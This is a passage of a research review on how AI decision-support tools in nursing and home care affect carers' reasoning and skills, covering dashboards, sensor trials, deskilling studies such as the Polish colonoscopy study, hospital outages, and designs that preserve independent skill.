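These are expectations, since nobody in the study had used either dashboard. Sixteen of the 24, including nine of the nurses, had a formal role in introducing digital technology, so they may have been more favourable to it than their colleagues. The study did not interview clients or relatives.

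### Seven prerequisites for responsible use

Lukkien sorts participants' suggestions into seven prerequisites. Five are fairly simple to apply to the woman of 84:

- **Regular deliberation on data collection.** Carers and clients should agree on what data a tool needs, and revisit the agreement. One nurse disliked watching people all day and preferred to study one moment, such as what happens around a ten o'clock dose of medicine. The woman might accept a bed sensor for three weeks, to find out why she gets up, and then have it removed.
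- **A balance between prompting and deciding.** The software should point out a concern and leave the response to the carers. "Up four times a night since Monday" helps the nurse, but an automatic request for sleeping tablets would go too far.
- **Gradual advances.** Features should become more complex only as people gain experience and trust. The team could use a plain chart of the woman's nights for six months before adding a prediction of falls.
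- **Customisation for every user.** A care coordinator pointed out that an assistant with little medical training may need the message "discuss this medicine with the nurse", which would only irritate a nurse. Clients differ too, and another woman of 84 might value her privacy more than her safety.
- **Routine use.** Carers should consult the tool as a matter of course but remain free to depart from it. A data specialist described an organisation where the coordinating practitioner and the manager must discuss every client whom an algorithm flags, after which carers still decide what to do.

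The data specialist's arrangement sensibly requires a conversation but does not require any treatment. But if the algorithm misses a problem because the woman's sensors show nothing unusual, nobody has to discuss her. The team could guard against this by having the assistants who see clients every day choose a few unflagged ones to discuss at each meeting.

### Measures against narrow perspectives

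A nurse in the study gave the example of an autistic man who often retreats to his room and feels good there. Software could flag him as at risk of loneliness. That sounds reasonable, but a carer who acted on it by taking him to group activities would overstimulate him.

As remedies, participants suggested that the screen show which data led to a result, present the result as advice, and offer more than one strategy. They also suggested that it include the client's background and the carers' own observations, and report good news as well as problems. Most participants also wanted training in how to question the output.

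Experiments give little support to some of these ideas. Calling the output "advice", or training people to be critical of it, relies on them knowing when to be critical, which participants in the Ohio State experiment could not reliably tell. In the sepsis experiment, offering physicians several strategies did not improve their choices.

Adding what carers know is more promising, because it supplies information the software lacks. For the autistic man, the screen could show: "Left his room twice this week, which is usual for him. Staff note: company tires him." A carer who has never met him would then have a reason to leave him in peace. However, comparing him with his own habits could hide a problem. If he became depressed, he would stay in his room as before, so someone still needs to ask him from time to time how he is.

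Hearing about good outcomes could help nurses learn. If the chart shows that the 84-year-old woman slept through five nights after her tablet was moved to the morning, the nurse learns that her own explanation was probably right. Without the chart, she might never find out, because people don't call a nurse to report that a patient slept well.

Poor design can create the opposite impression. The first Dutch scenario was based on a real dashboard from a project called HAAL. *A Dashboard for Managing an Ecosystem and People With Dementia*, the 2025 protocol for a later pilot, explains that the software compares readings with both public standards and the person's own pattern, and that the worst reading sets the overall status. Suppose there are ten readings, each of which gives a false warning on 5% of days, independently of the others:

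chance of at least one false warning = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

Even if each reading were 95% reliable, a healthy client would then appear to have a problem on two days in five, so the software could make ordinary old age look like a list of problems.

### Human-centric learning loops

In a human-centric learning loop, carers help design the tool, correct it during use and teach one another how to interpret it. Participants suggested that carers could set each client's alarm threshold, record what they did about a warning and why, and enter important facts the system had missed. One nurse described a client who absolutely refuses physiotherapy, which the software recommends every time. The nurse wanted to tell the system that physiotherapy was no longer an option, so that it would look for the next best one.

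Such corrections save time and also lead the nurse to state her own interpretation. If she has to explain why a red mark beside "eating" doesn't worry her, she may write that the client's daughter brings meals at weekends, which a colleague can check. If the nurse finds that she has no explanation, she has a good reason to check whether there is food in the fridge.

A feedback loop can also make the software repeat a team's mistake. If the carers get tired of warnings about the woman's nights, they might record that she "always sleeps badly" and raise the threshold. If she later gets a bladder infection, the higher threshold keeps the alarm from going off. Corrections should therefore expire. The software could prompt the carers after two months to check whether the note still holds, and someone could ask the other client whether he would now try physiotherapy.

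### What happened in real homes

In *The evaluation of a decision support system integrating assistive technology*, Nap, Stolwijk and colleagues (2024) tried out the HAAL dashboard and its devices with 13 people with dementia, 13 relatives and 15 professional carers in the Netherlands, Italy and Taiwan. The devices were real, but the dashboard showed fictional data.

The devices often could not tell who was doing what. When visiting carers opened the fridge, the system counted it as the client's activity, and the smart mattress did the same when visitors sat on a bed in the living room. Pets could trigger the movement sensors. A medicine dispenser could show that someone had taken a tablet out, but not that the client had swallowed it. For the 84-year-old woman, this could be worse than having no data, because if the assistant opened the fridge every morning, it would look as if the woman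 were eating.

Dutch carers noticed that the dashboard showed activities in an illogical order, and asked for a button to confirm or discard each event. This would create a small learning loop, but only if the person pressing the button knows what happened. A nurse visiting on Tuesday can't say who opened the fridge on Sunday, so a daughter or assistant who was there would have to confirm or discard that event.

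Italian carers, by contrast, said that the data were accurate and that they intended to use them in practice. They may have been thinking of the finished product. Even so, the contrast shows that a statement of trust is weak evidence that anyone has checked the data. The same carers said that their professional judgement would remain decisive.

Nursing homes have more staff on hand, but software makes mistakes there too. *Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026) describes a language model that writes care notes from recorded conversations in Austrian nursing homes. The project involved 24 care workers and 19 residents, and recorded 40 real care interactions. All the summaries contained useful information, but they also included inaccurate or irrelevant content, and the model sometimes drew wrong inferences. If a resident says she isn't hungry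 because her son is bringing cake, a note of "poor appetite" could mislead a weekend nurse who has never met her.

*Enhancing Quality of Resident Care and Staff Efficiency Through Implementation of Sensors*, a 2025 study at several long-term care sites, reports that staff recommended reviewing trends in residents' night-time heart rate and breathing at handovers and care-plan meetings. These seem better occasions for reflection than a phone alert, since the people who know the resident are in the same room and nobody has to act within minutes. The recommendation is staff advice, not a tested method.

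### How much evidence exists

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Home-Care and Community Nursing*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for studies published between January 2020 and May 2026 and found 16 relevant original studies among 3,254 records. Most developed a tool or checked its accuracy, and only a few tested one in everyday care. Five reported results for patients or services, such as greater physical independence among people recovering from a stroke. Wang and colleagues warn that these results don't establish that the tools work, and they did not formally assess the studies' quality.

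Tools can also be less accurate in people's homes. One tool in the review, which assessed wounds from photographs that patients sent in, performed differently across skin tones. Nurses quoted by DHInsights, a trade publication, doubted that image recognition could replace what they see and smell at the bedside. One said that a photograph can make the film on a wound look yellow when it is grey-green.

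The larger trials are not very encouraging. *Decision Support Tools in Adult Long-term Care Facilities*, a 2022 review, describes a trial in 63 care homes with 658 residents. Software used staff's assessments of residents with challenging behaviour to produce individual action plans, but the number of incidents did not differ significantly between the groups. *Passive Remote Monitoring Technologies’ Influence on Home Care Clients’ Ability to Stay* (Donelle, Hiebert and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of sensors in several Canadian provinces. Sucharitrak describes the results of such monitoring as mixed and often limited. Both trials concern outcomes for residents or clients, so even a clear success would not have shown how nurses reasoned.

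### What nurses' ratings of a tool leave open

The benefits that Wang and colleagues found in their 16 studies include a lighter workload as perceived by nurses. Such ratings provide little information about reflection. In a hypothetical trial, some home-visit nurses use a chat assistant based on clinical guidelines, and others have no outside help. Those with the assistant report less effort and more confidence, but nobody measures the quality of their reasoning.

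Reducing effort helps a nurse with eight visits in a day, but it can happen in two ways. Suppose two nurses ask the assistant about the woman who gets up at night. The first reads that infections and new medicines are common causes, and uses the time saved to ask the care assistant when the trouble began. The second copies the answer into the care plan. Both would report less effort, although the first thought more about her patient and the second hardly thought at all.

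Users' confidence doesn't show whether an explanation is correct either. In the trial by Teng and colleagues, misleading explanations raised medical students' confidence about as much as correct ones did. Ratings of effort can even give the wrong impression, since people in the meal experiment found the forcing versions of the software more complex, yet those versions reduced over-reliance.

Comparing the assistant with no help would add to the uncertainty, because a home-visit nurse can normally open a guideline or phone a colleague, though the colleague may not answer at once. Nurses might feel just as confident with a printed copy of the same guidelines, which would mean the benefit came from having a reference rather than from the AI. The ratings would also be too favourable if nurses who found the assistant unhelpful were more likely to drop out of the trial.

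To learn about reflection, researchers would have to ask both groups what they think is wrong, why, and what would change their minds. Experienced home-visit nurses could then score the answers without knowing who had used the assistant. A Dutch project shows why ratings are not enough. Thoma-Lürken, Bleijlevens and Hamers (2019, *Computerized decision support*) developed an app for nurses who care for people with dementia in the community and tested it in a laboratory experiment. The nurses saw potential value in it for their work, but the project did not prove that it improved their decisions.

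## Do professionals lose skill when they work with AI?

A tool can improve nurses' decisions while they use it but leave them less able to manage without it. It is unclear how often this happens. One study found that experienced doctors performed worse without AI a few months after they started using it than they had before, but a longer study found no decline. No published study seems to have tracked nurses' skills before and after they started working with AI.

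### Three kinds of harm

**Deskilling** is the loss of a skill through disuse. For example, a nurse who is good at spotting deteriorating patients might work for five years on a ward where software flags them, then move to a ward without it and miss patients she would once have caught.

**Never-skilling** means failing to acquire a skill because the tool did the work during training. A colleague who trained on the ward with the software may never have learned to spot these patients.

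**Mis-skilling** means learning the tool's errors. If the software regularly gives confused older patients a low score, a nurse may come to see new confusion as a normal part of old age and take that belief to her next job.

Berzin and Topol use the three terms together in *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*, a 2025 Lancet article. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that expertise varies across a clinician's practice, so experienced staff can also suffer the harms usually associated with trainees. A nurse with 20 years on surgical wards might never learn to recognise a rare complication if a chat assistant always identified it for her.

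The evidence for never-skilling and mis-skilling is weak. Monnerat's *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* describes never-skilling as a risk model and a research agenda, because direct causal evidence from clinical trainees is lacking. As evidence of mis-skilling, *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites clinicians who abandoned correct judgements after receiving wrong advice. These clinicians followed an error, but researchers would have to find them repeating it without the tool to show that they had learned it.

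### Lost practice and lost feedback

According to *Ontological deskilling*, clinicians who delegate a task lose opportunities for repetition, correction and consolidation. The nurse caring for the surgical patient in the earlier sections gets such an opportunity whenever she compares his condition with the day before. If software flags him first, she may examine him just as carefully, but she is checking whether the alarm is right instead of looking for patients who are getting worse. When she later hears that he had a leak, she learns that the software was right but not whether she would have noticed without it.

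Skill loss is hard to see because a nurse's results may stay good for as long as the AI tool works. Natali (2025) describes deskilling as gradual and often imperceptible, and finds no systematic evidence on how, when and for whom AI causes it in health care.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. Colonoscopy is closer to a nurse's noticing than most medical work is, because the doctor has to look for something that may not be there.

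Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. From then on, doctors performed colonoscopies with or without AI, assigned at random by date. The study compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience. Zhou (2025) summarises the study's methods and results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

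| Examinations without AI | Before (795) | After (648) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at least one adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.009 |
| Average number of adenomas found | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.071 |
| Average number of advanced adenomas found | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.92 |
| Found cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.35 |

The study's main outcome, the detection rate in the first row, fell by 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

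Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, said in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* that he knew of no earlier study suggesting that regular AI use harms health professionals' ability to do a task that matters to patients.

### Could something else explain the fall?

The study did not compare these doctors with others who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop in detection. The proportion of patients who were women also fell, from 62% before the change to 55% afterwards. This cannot explain the drop in detection, because doctors find adenomas more often in men, so detection should have risen. Unrecorded differences between the patients could still explain it.

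Zhou also points out that the study did not report withdrawal time, the time the doctor spends looking while drawing the camera back out. If the doctors were busier in the second period and hurried, they would have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill.

Detection was also fairly low in the examinations with AI, at 25.3%. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors' searching may have worsened too much for the AI to make up for it. The gap between 25.3% and the original 28.4% is also small enough to be due to chance.

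Critics also cite the secondary outcomes, but these are weaker evidence against a loss of skill than they appear. They did not fall significantly, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes as difficult to reconcile with a genuine loss of skill. However, the average number of adenomas found fell by about 20%, almost the same proportion as the detection rate, and this fall narrowly missed statistical significance. The average for advanced adenomas did not fall, but doctors found so few that the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about half to a rise of about half.

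The speed of the change is a stronger reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill. People with 28 years' experience seem unlikely to lose a skill through disuse in three months, especially when they are still using it. Of the 1,382 examinations counted after AI was introduced, the doctors did 47% without it. A change of habit is more plausible. Zhou cites an eye-tracking study of colonoscopy videos in which viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was marking growths. If doctors keep this narrower gaze when the AI is off, they will miss adenomas, but they might recover quickly once they know about the habit.

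The study also can't show whether most of the doctors got worse or only a few did, because it included only 19 of them and too few examinations to analyse each doctor separately. *Augmentation or erosion?* reasonably calls the result an early signal and notes that it does not show a lasting loss.

### A longer study that found no decline

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (*Endoscopy*, 2025) followed one centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed AI in half its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers then matched patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it, which left 4,712 patients, half in each group.

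They tracked detection with a cumulative sum, a running total that moves one way when a doctor finds an adenoma and the other way when she doesn't. A lasting change in performance shows up as a bend in the line. In examinations without AI, doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced kept up their higher detection rate, and their learning curve accelerated. Doctors who had started below 25% showed no significant change.

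Three years is long enough for a lasting loss to appear, so this study deserves more weight than the Polish one on that question. However, it took place at a single centre and left out novices, who might be the most vulnerable. The matching makes the comparison between examinations with and without AI fairer, but deskilling is a change over time, and only the 2,356 patients examined without AI can be used to measure it. The study also had no group of doctors who never used AI, so it cannot show whether those who did would have improved more without it.

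Both results may be right. Detection could dip when AI is introduced and recover as doctors get used to switching between rooms, or something specific to the Polish centres could have caused the fall. In both studies, doctors continued to do many examinations unaided. A nurse whose early warning system runs on every patient, on every shift, doesn't get that regular practice without it.

### Giving up sooner

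Randomised experiments can show more clearly whether AI causes a drop in unaided performance. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. Participants solved fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, or answered reading comprehension questions. Some participants worked alone, while the others had GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, the researchers had already given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so participants could get the solution by typing "answer?". After 5 to 12 problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

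Participants could skip any problem. They knew that wrong answers cost them nothing, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI: AI group / control group | Skipped: AI group / control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

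All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but someone who could not do fractions could pass this check by copying the AI's answers. This left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers decided whom to exclude using a short test that everyone took before the AI was available. The gap in correct answers was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first experiment, and the smaller figure is more trustworthy for fractions.

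How well people later worked alone seemed to depend on how they had used the AI. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mostly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and those who had not used the AI at all solved 89%. People chose how to use the AI, so these results may partly reflect existing differences between them. The groups did not differ significantly on the earlier test, but it had only three easy questions and could have missed differences in ability or determination.

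### What 15 minutes can show about a career

Each experiment lasted about 13 to 15 minutes and randomly assigned who got the AI. The experiments are therefore good evidence that easy access to answers can make people do worse and give up sooner straight afterwards. They cannot show deskilling, because people don't forget how to multiply fractions in 15 minutes. The AI group may have done worse because they had missed some practice that the control group got, or because some were annoyed to lose the help.

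Liu and colleagues propose two reasons for the drop in persistence. People who get answers in seconds may start to feel that ordinary effort takes too long, and they also learn less about what they can do alone. Either effect could build up over years of daily use, because each request for help would make the next problem feel harder. But the drop could also be gone by the next morning. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterward and say they don't know how long it lasts.

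We therefore can't multiply a 6-point drop after one session by the number of shifts in a nurse's career. Nurses also have much stronger reasons to persist than people paid a few dollars regardless of their score. A nurse can't skip a patient, but late in a night shift she can settle for the first explanation that fits.

Longer studies of students had similar results. Liu and colleagues cite one in which high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, and another in which undergraduates did worse after coursework with AI. These students were still learning the material, so the studies are more relevant to never-skilling than to experienced nurses losing skill.

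### No long-term data on nurses

Research on AI in nursing has generally not measured how nurses' unaided skill changes over time. *Nurses’ Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, for example, surveyed 210 intensive care nurses in Egypt and interviewed 14. It measured at a single point in time how they approach decisions and how much care they miss.

Student nurses have taken part in more experiments, and the results are fairly encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice Education*, a meta-analysis, found that teaching with AI improved critical thinking by 0.43 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, the average student taught with AI would outscore about two thirds of the comparison group. This is evidence against never-skilling only if the students took the tests without AI and the gain lasts. *Advancing Nursing Through Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic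 review, describes the educational benefits found so far as short-term and calls for longer studies.

### What happens when the computers go down

Computer outages look like a natural test of what nurses can do unaided. In May 2024 a cyberattack cut off many electronic systems at Ascension, an American chain of about 140 hospitals, and key ones stayed down for roughly a month.

In KCUR's *3 weeks into Ascension cyberattack, Kansas nurses raise patient safety concerns* (2024), a neonatal nurse in Wichita described checking by hand that sick and preterm babies were getting the right doses. An intensive care nurse had to phone several departments for basic facts such as a patient's allergies. One new patient arrived with paperwork for someone else who had the same first name. Doctors and nurses elsewhere in the Ascension chain reported medication errors and missing safety checks to KFF Health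 News.

These problems do not show that nurses had lost skill. The outage took away information, automatic checks and quick communication at once, while the nurses said they were short of staff. Even a nurse who was used to paper charts and made no arithmetic errors would have struggled to find an allergy recorded only on a server. Hospitals had also got rid of the carbon-copy forms and fax machines that once made paper charting quicker.

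The clearest sign of a missing skill comes from *Hard Reboot* (Diavolo, 2024), an article in the nurses' union magazine, which reports that many newer nurses had never charted on paper. Colleagues who remembered how ran a crash course on the first day and stayed on hand for the next few. This is never-skilling, since the newer nurses had no paper-charting skill to lose. The gap was fairly easy to fix while some of the staff still knew how to chart on paper, but in 20 years few of them will.

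Research on outages has mostly measured things other than lost skill. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, collected 316 reported harms from 59 studies and from posts on Reddit, including harms from failed ward alarms and fetal monitoring, but a list of harms can't separate the effects of lost skill from those of lost equipment. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* cites a comparison in which patients spent 10% longer in the operating room during downtime and stayed in hospital 4% longer after surgery. Fox, in *EHR Training With Escape Rooms For New Nurses Shows Results*, reported that new nurses at an American hospital group felt more confident after practising for outages in an escape room, but this doesn't show that they performed better.

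One simulation did test whether nurses notice faulty monitors. In *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment*, Willing, Dresen and colleagues (2021) staged an attack on patient monitors with 20 intensive care nurses, and 12 realised that something was wrong with the monitors. It is worrying that eight did not, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether years of working with monitors made them worse at noticing such faults.

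### Which nursing skills are exposed?

Without direct evidence, the best guide is to ask how much practice and feedback a tool takes away from each skill.

**Noticing change** is a skill at risk because early warning systems do part of it for every patient, all day. A nurse who plans her rounds by the coloured icons will less often compare a patient's condition today with yesterday's herself. But she still washes, feeds and talks to patients, so she still has chances to notice things that no score includes, such as a man who has stopped joking. The risk is probably greater for a nurse who monitors patients remotely.

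Prioritising may be more fragile. If software ranks eight patients by risk, the nurse no longer has to decide whom to see first. Nurses have always had poor feedback on this decision, because they rarely find out what would have happened if they had seen the patients in a different order. There may be a parallel in aviation, where Margondai and colleagues report that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their awareness of the situation, their ability to diagnose failures and their sense of what to do next. By analogy, a nurse would still insert drips well but would lose some of her ability to judge which patient needs one most urgently.

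**Calculating** is the skill that computers have already taken over most completely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a baby weighing 1.2 kg needs 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the solution contains 10 mg per millilitre:

volume = weight × dose per kilogram ÷ concentration = 1.2 × 5 ÷ 10 = 0.6 ml

A nurse who has not calculated doses by hand for years can relearn the formula in an afternoon, but she would need longer to rebuild her sense of which answers are plausible. If someone mistakenly enters a small baby's weight as 12 kg, the software will correctly calculate 6 ml from that figure, and she needs to see at once that this is far too much for the baby.

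### Is losing some skills an acceptable trade?

Few people regret that nurses no longer draw temperature charts by hand. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care* treats some deskilling as an inevitable part of making care cheaper and more efficient. Earlier fears that technology would erode skills have proved exaggerated. Margondai and colleagues cite meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills.

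The colonoscopy figures show how such a trade could work out. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 trials in which AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%, a gain of 8 percentage points. Suppose doctors also lose the 6 points found in Poland whenever they work without it. Patients as a group still benefit unless the AI is missing from more than 57% of examinations:

break-even share without AI = gain with AI ÷ (gain with AI + loss without it) = 8 ÷ (8 + 6) = 57%

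The gain may be smaller than it looks. Yuichi Mori, the Polish study's senior author, suggested to The ASCO Post that regular use of AI may already have made doctors in earlier trials worse without it. If they had already lost 6 points, AI would improve on their original performance by only 2, and the break-even share would fall to 2 ÷ 8, or 25%. Hospital computers are unavailable far less often than that, so on these figures AI would still improve performance overall.

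This calculation includes only the harm from being without the tool. A nurse also needs her own skill while the tool is working, to recognise when it is wrong. Calculators almost never make mistakes, so a student loses little by trusting one. Ong and colleagues doubt that the comparison holds for AI, which is increasingly used for judgement and interpretation.

It seems reasonable to let a skill go if the tool rarely makes mistakes, staff can tell immediately when it has failed, and they can relearn the skill quickly. Paper charting meets these conditions as long as somebody remembers how to teach it. Dose arithmetic mostly meets them too, provided nurses can still tell a plausible dose from an absurd one. Noticing that a patient has changed does not meet them, because when an early warning system misses a patient, the screen looks the same as it does when the patient is well. A nurse who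 has lost the habit of checking for herself then has no reason to go and look.

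## Which designs preserve skill over time?

If nurses must keep the skill of noticing that a patient has changed, a tool that helps them notice has to leave them able to do it alone. People build such skills by working on real problems and finding out how they did, so a design preserves skill to the extent that it leaves nurses some of the work and lets them learn the result.

Several designs leave more of the work to the user than ordinary AI tools do. In experiments, people who used these designs mostly did better without help afterwards than people who used ordinary tools. But the participants were mainly school pupils or lay adults, and most took the final test in the same session as the practice.

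### Hints instead of answers

The drop in unaided mathematics scores that Liu and colleagues cite comes from a trial at a Turkish high school, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). Nearly 1,000 pupils received one of three kinds of help with practice problems. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another could also use GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The trial ran in about 50 classrooms, with four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

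| Assistant | Practice grades, compared with textbooks only | Later exam without AI, compared with textbooks only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

GPT Tutor's hints prevented most of the harm but did not add to what pupils learned. Pupils who used it got practice grades more than double those of pupils with textbooks, but did no better in the exam. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that pupils who used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they had learned.

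A guarded assistant would suit a newly qualified nurse who is working through practice cases. It suits a ward less well, because a nurse who urgently needs to know whether two drugs are safe together should get the answer. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) also cites research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners, and other work suggesting that users get around the restrictions. For example, a nurse who gets a question back from the hospital's assistant can open an ordinary chatbot on her phone.

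### Showing people how they use the assistant

Maier and colleagues therefore left full answers available and tried to change how often people asked for them. In August 2026, 704 adults in the United Kingdom practised ten fraction problems and saw the correct solution after each. Most had an assistant that offered guidance by default and gave the full answer only on request. Everyone then solved six new problems alone.

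Some participants got a short message after each practice problem describing how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their own practice, and what to watch for in their understanding. An invented example is: "You asked for the complete answer, so you did not practise finding the common denominator. Notice whether you could start the next one." The message gave no advice about how much help to ask for.

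Others earned ten points for a correct answer if they had worked alone or with guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value.

| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Correct on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI and message | 13% | 67% |
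| AI and points | 15% | 58% |
| AI, message and points | 10% | 64% |

The message roughly halved the odds that a person would ask for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half (odds ratio 1.51). The points had no significant effect on either. The odds ratios describe the change for an individual and look larger than the differences between groups, which were about five percentage points on each measure.

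The result is promising but fragile. Maier and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. The plausible range for requests, 0.22 to 1.00, just reaches 1, which means no effect, and the range for test answers, 0.98 to 2.33, includes it. There was also little harm to prevent, since people with the assistant alone did not do significantly worse than people without AI. The group that got only the message scored about the same as people who had practised with no assistant.

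The message seems to have worked by keeping people from making a habit of asking for full answers. Just under 40% of people asked for a full answer at least once, whether or not they got the message. After asking for one, 70% of those without the message asked for another on the next problem, compared with 56% of those who got it. The points led people to use the assistant less overall, but full answers made up 63% of the help they asked for, compared with 51% in the group that got only the message.

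A chat assistant for nurses could produce a similar monthly note, such as "In 14 of 20 conversations, you asked what to do before saying what you thought was wrong." Only the nurse should see it. If her manager also received it, she would have a reason to hide her questions, including some that protect patients.

### How long people think before they ask

A count of requests for help doesn't show whether a nurse asked after ten seconds or after ten minutes of thought. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, measured this difference with 124 American graduates. Participants put six objects in order using five logical rules. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to an AI, and then alone again. Each request to the AI revealed the correct position of one object and cost a small part of the participant's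 bonus.

For each participant, the researchers calculated the share of time spent on a puzzle before the first request. People with a higher share improved more between the first and last rounds. In the researchers' model, one extra minute of independent work out of the 20 was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the last round. The number of requests did not predict improvement once the model accounted for initial ability.

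This is an association, and its plausible range almost includes zero. People who enjoy puzzles may both persist longer and improve more. Only 49 participants asked the AI for anything, so the evidence about when to ask is limited. The experiment did assign the price of a request at random. People who paid less per request seemed to ask more often, and they seemed to improve less than people without AI, but both differences could be due to chance.

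Performance with the AI was also a misleading guide to later skill. When the researchers used middle-round scores to predict last-round scores, they overestimated the people who had used the AI and underestimated those who had not. A hospital that judges a new nurse by her decisions with a tool could likewise overestimate her skill.

### Explanations without a recommendation

Decision-support tools usually give advice before the nurse asks for it, so the most relevant experiments are those that changed the advice itself. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, showed people pairs of meals and asked which contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Participants met each fact three times, with different meals. The first question tested what they already knew,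 the second came with one of several kinds of help or feedback, and the third tested what they had learned.

The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that people achieved:

learning gain = (later score − first score) ÷ (1 − first score)

Someone who rises from 50% to 67% has a gain of 0.17 ÷ 0.50 = 0.34. Gajos and Mamykina ran three experiments, each comparing one form of AI help with two kinds of feedback that people got after answering without AI.

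| AI help in the experiment | Gain with this help | Gain with "correct" or "not quite" | Gain with "correct" or "not quite" and an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation before the choice | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own choice first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only, before the choice | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three forms of AI help improved people's choices while it was available. Only the explanation without a recommendation led to more learning than the simplest feedback, and repeating that experiment with new participants gave the same result. People who saw only an explanation, such as a fact about avocados, had to work out which meal it favoured, while those who also saw a recommendation could skip that step.

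The second row shows a disappointing result for designs that make people judge first, which had the best record against over-reliance. People who committed to an answer and then read the explanation showed no measurable learning. The same explanations taught people well when they were also told whether their answer was right. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may read feedback on their own performance more carefully than an AI's optional comments. If so, judging first protects a nurse against over-reliance in the current decision but won't by itself improve her later decisions.

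The simulated AI was always right in these experiments, so they do not show what people learn from misleading explanations. The participants were lay people, and the paid ones typically finished in six minutes. People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the explanations alone (0.39) than others did (0.26).

On the surgical patient's screen, this design might show "Passing little urine after surgery can be an early sign of poor circulation" and leave the nurse to decide what follows. It would be the wrong design for a patient who needs treatment within minutes.

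### Explaining the likely mistake

A tool can also teach while giving recommendations if its explanations address what the user was probably thinking. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. They asked 628 American adults to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional people, such as a 62-year-old woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible.

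An ordinary explanation listed every reason why pilates suited her. The contrastive explanation began with the answer people were likely to give. They read that many would choose resistance training, which may build muscle better, but that pilates does more for flexibility. To predict that answer, the researchers trained a model on choices that other lay people had made without help.

Participants did five cases alone, 14 with their version of the help, and five more alone. These were their scores on the last five, adjusted for how well they had started:

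| Help during the 14 cases | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Recommendation with ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Recommendation contrasted with a randomly chosen exercise | 41% |
| Own choice first, then a contrast with that choice | 43% |
| Recommendation contrasted with the likely human choice | 47% |

The contrast with the likely choice did better than the ordinary explanation, and the difference was statistically significant. Its lead over the contrast with a random exercise could be due to chance, so part of the benefit may come from seeing any comparison at all. The group without help practised just as much but ended close to the 30% that unaided people had scored in the researchers' earlier trials, so practice alone seems to have taught them little.

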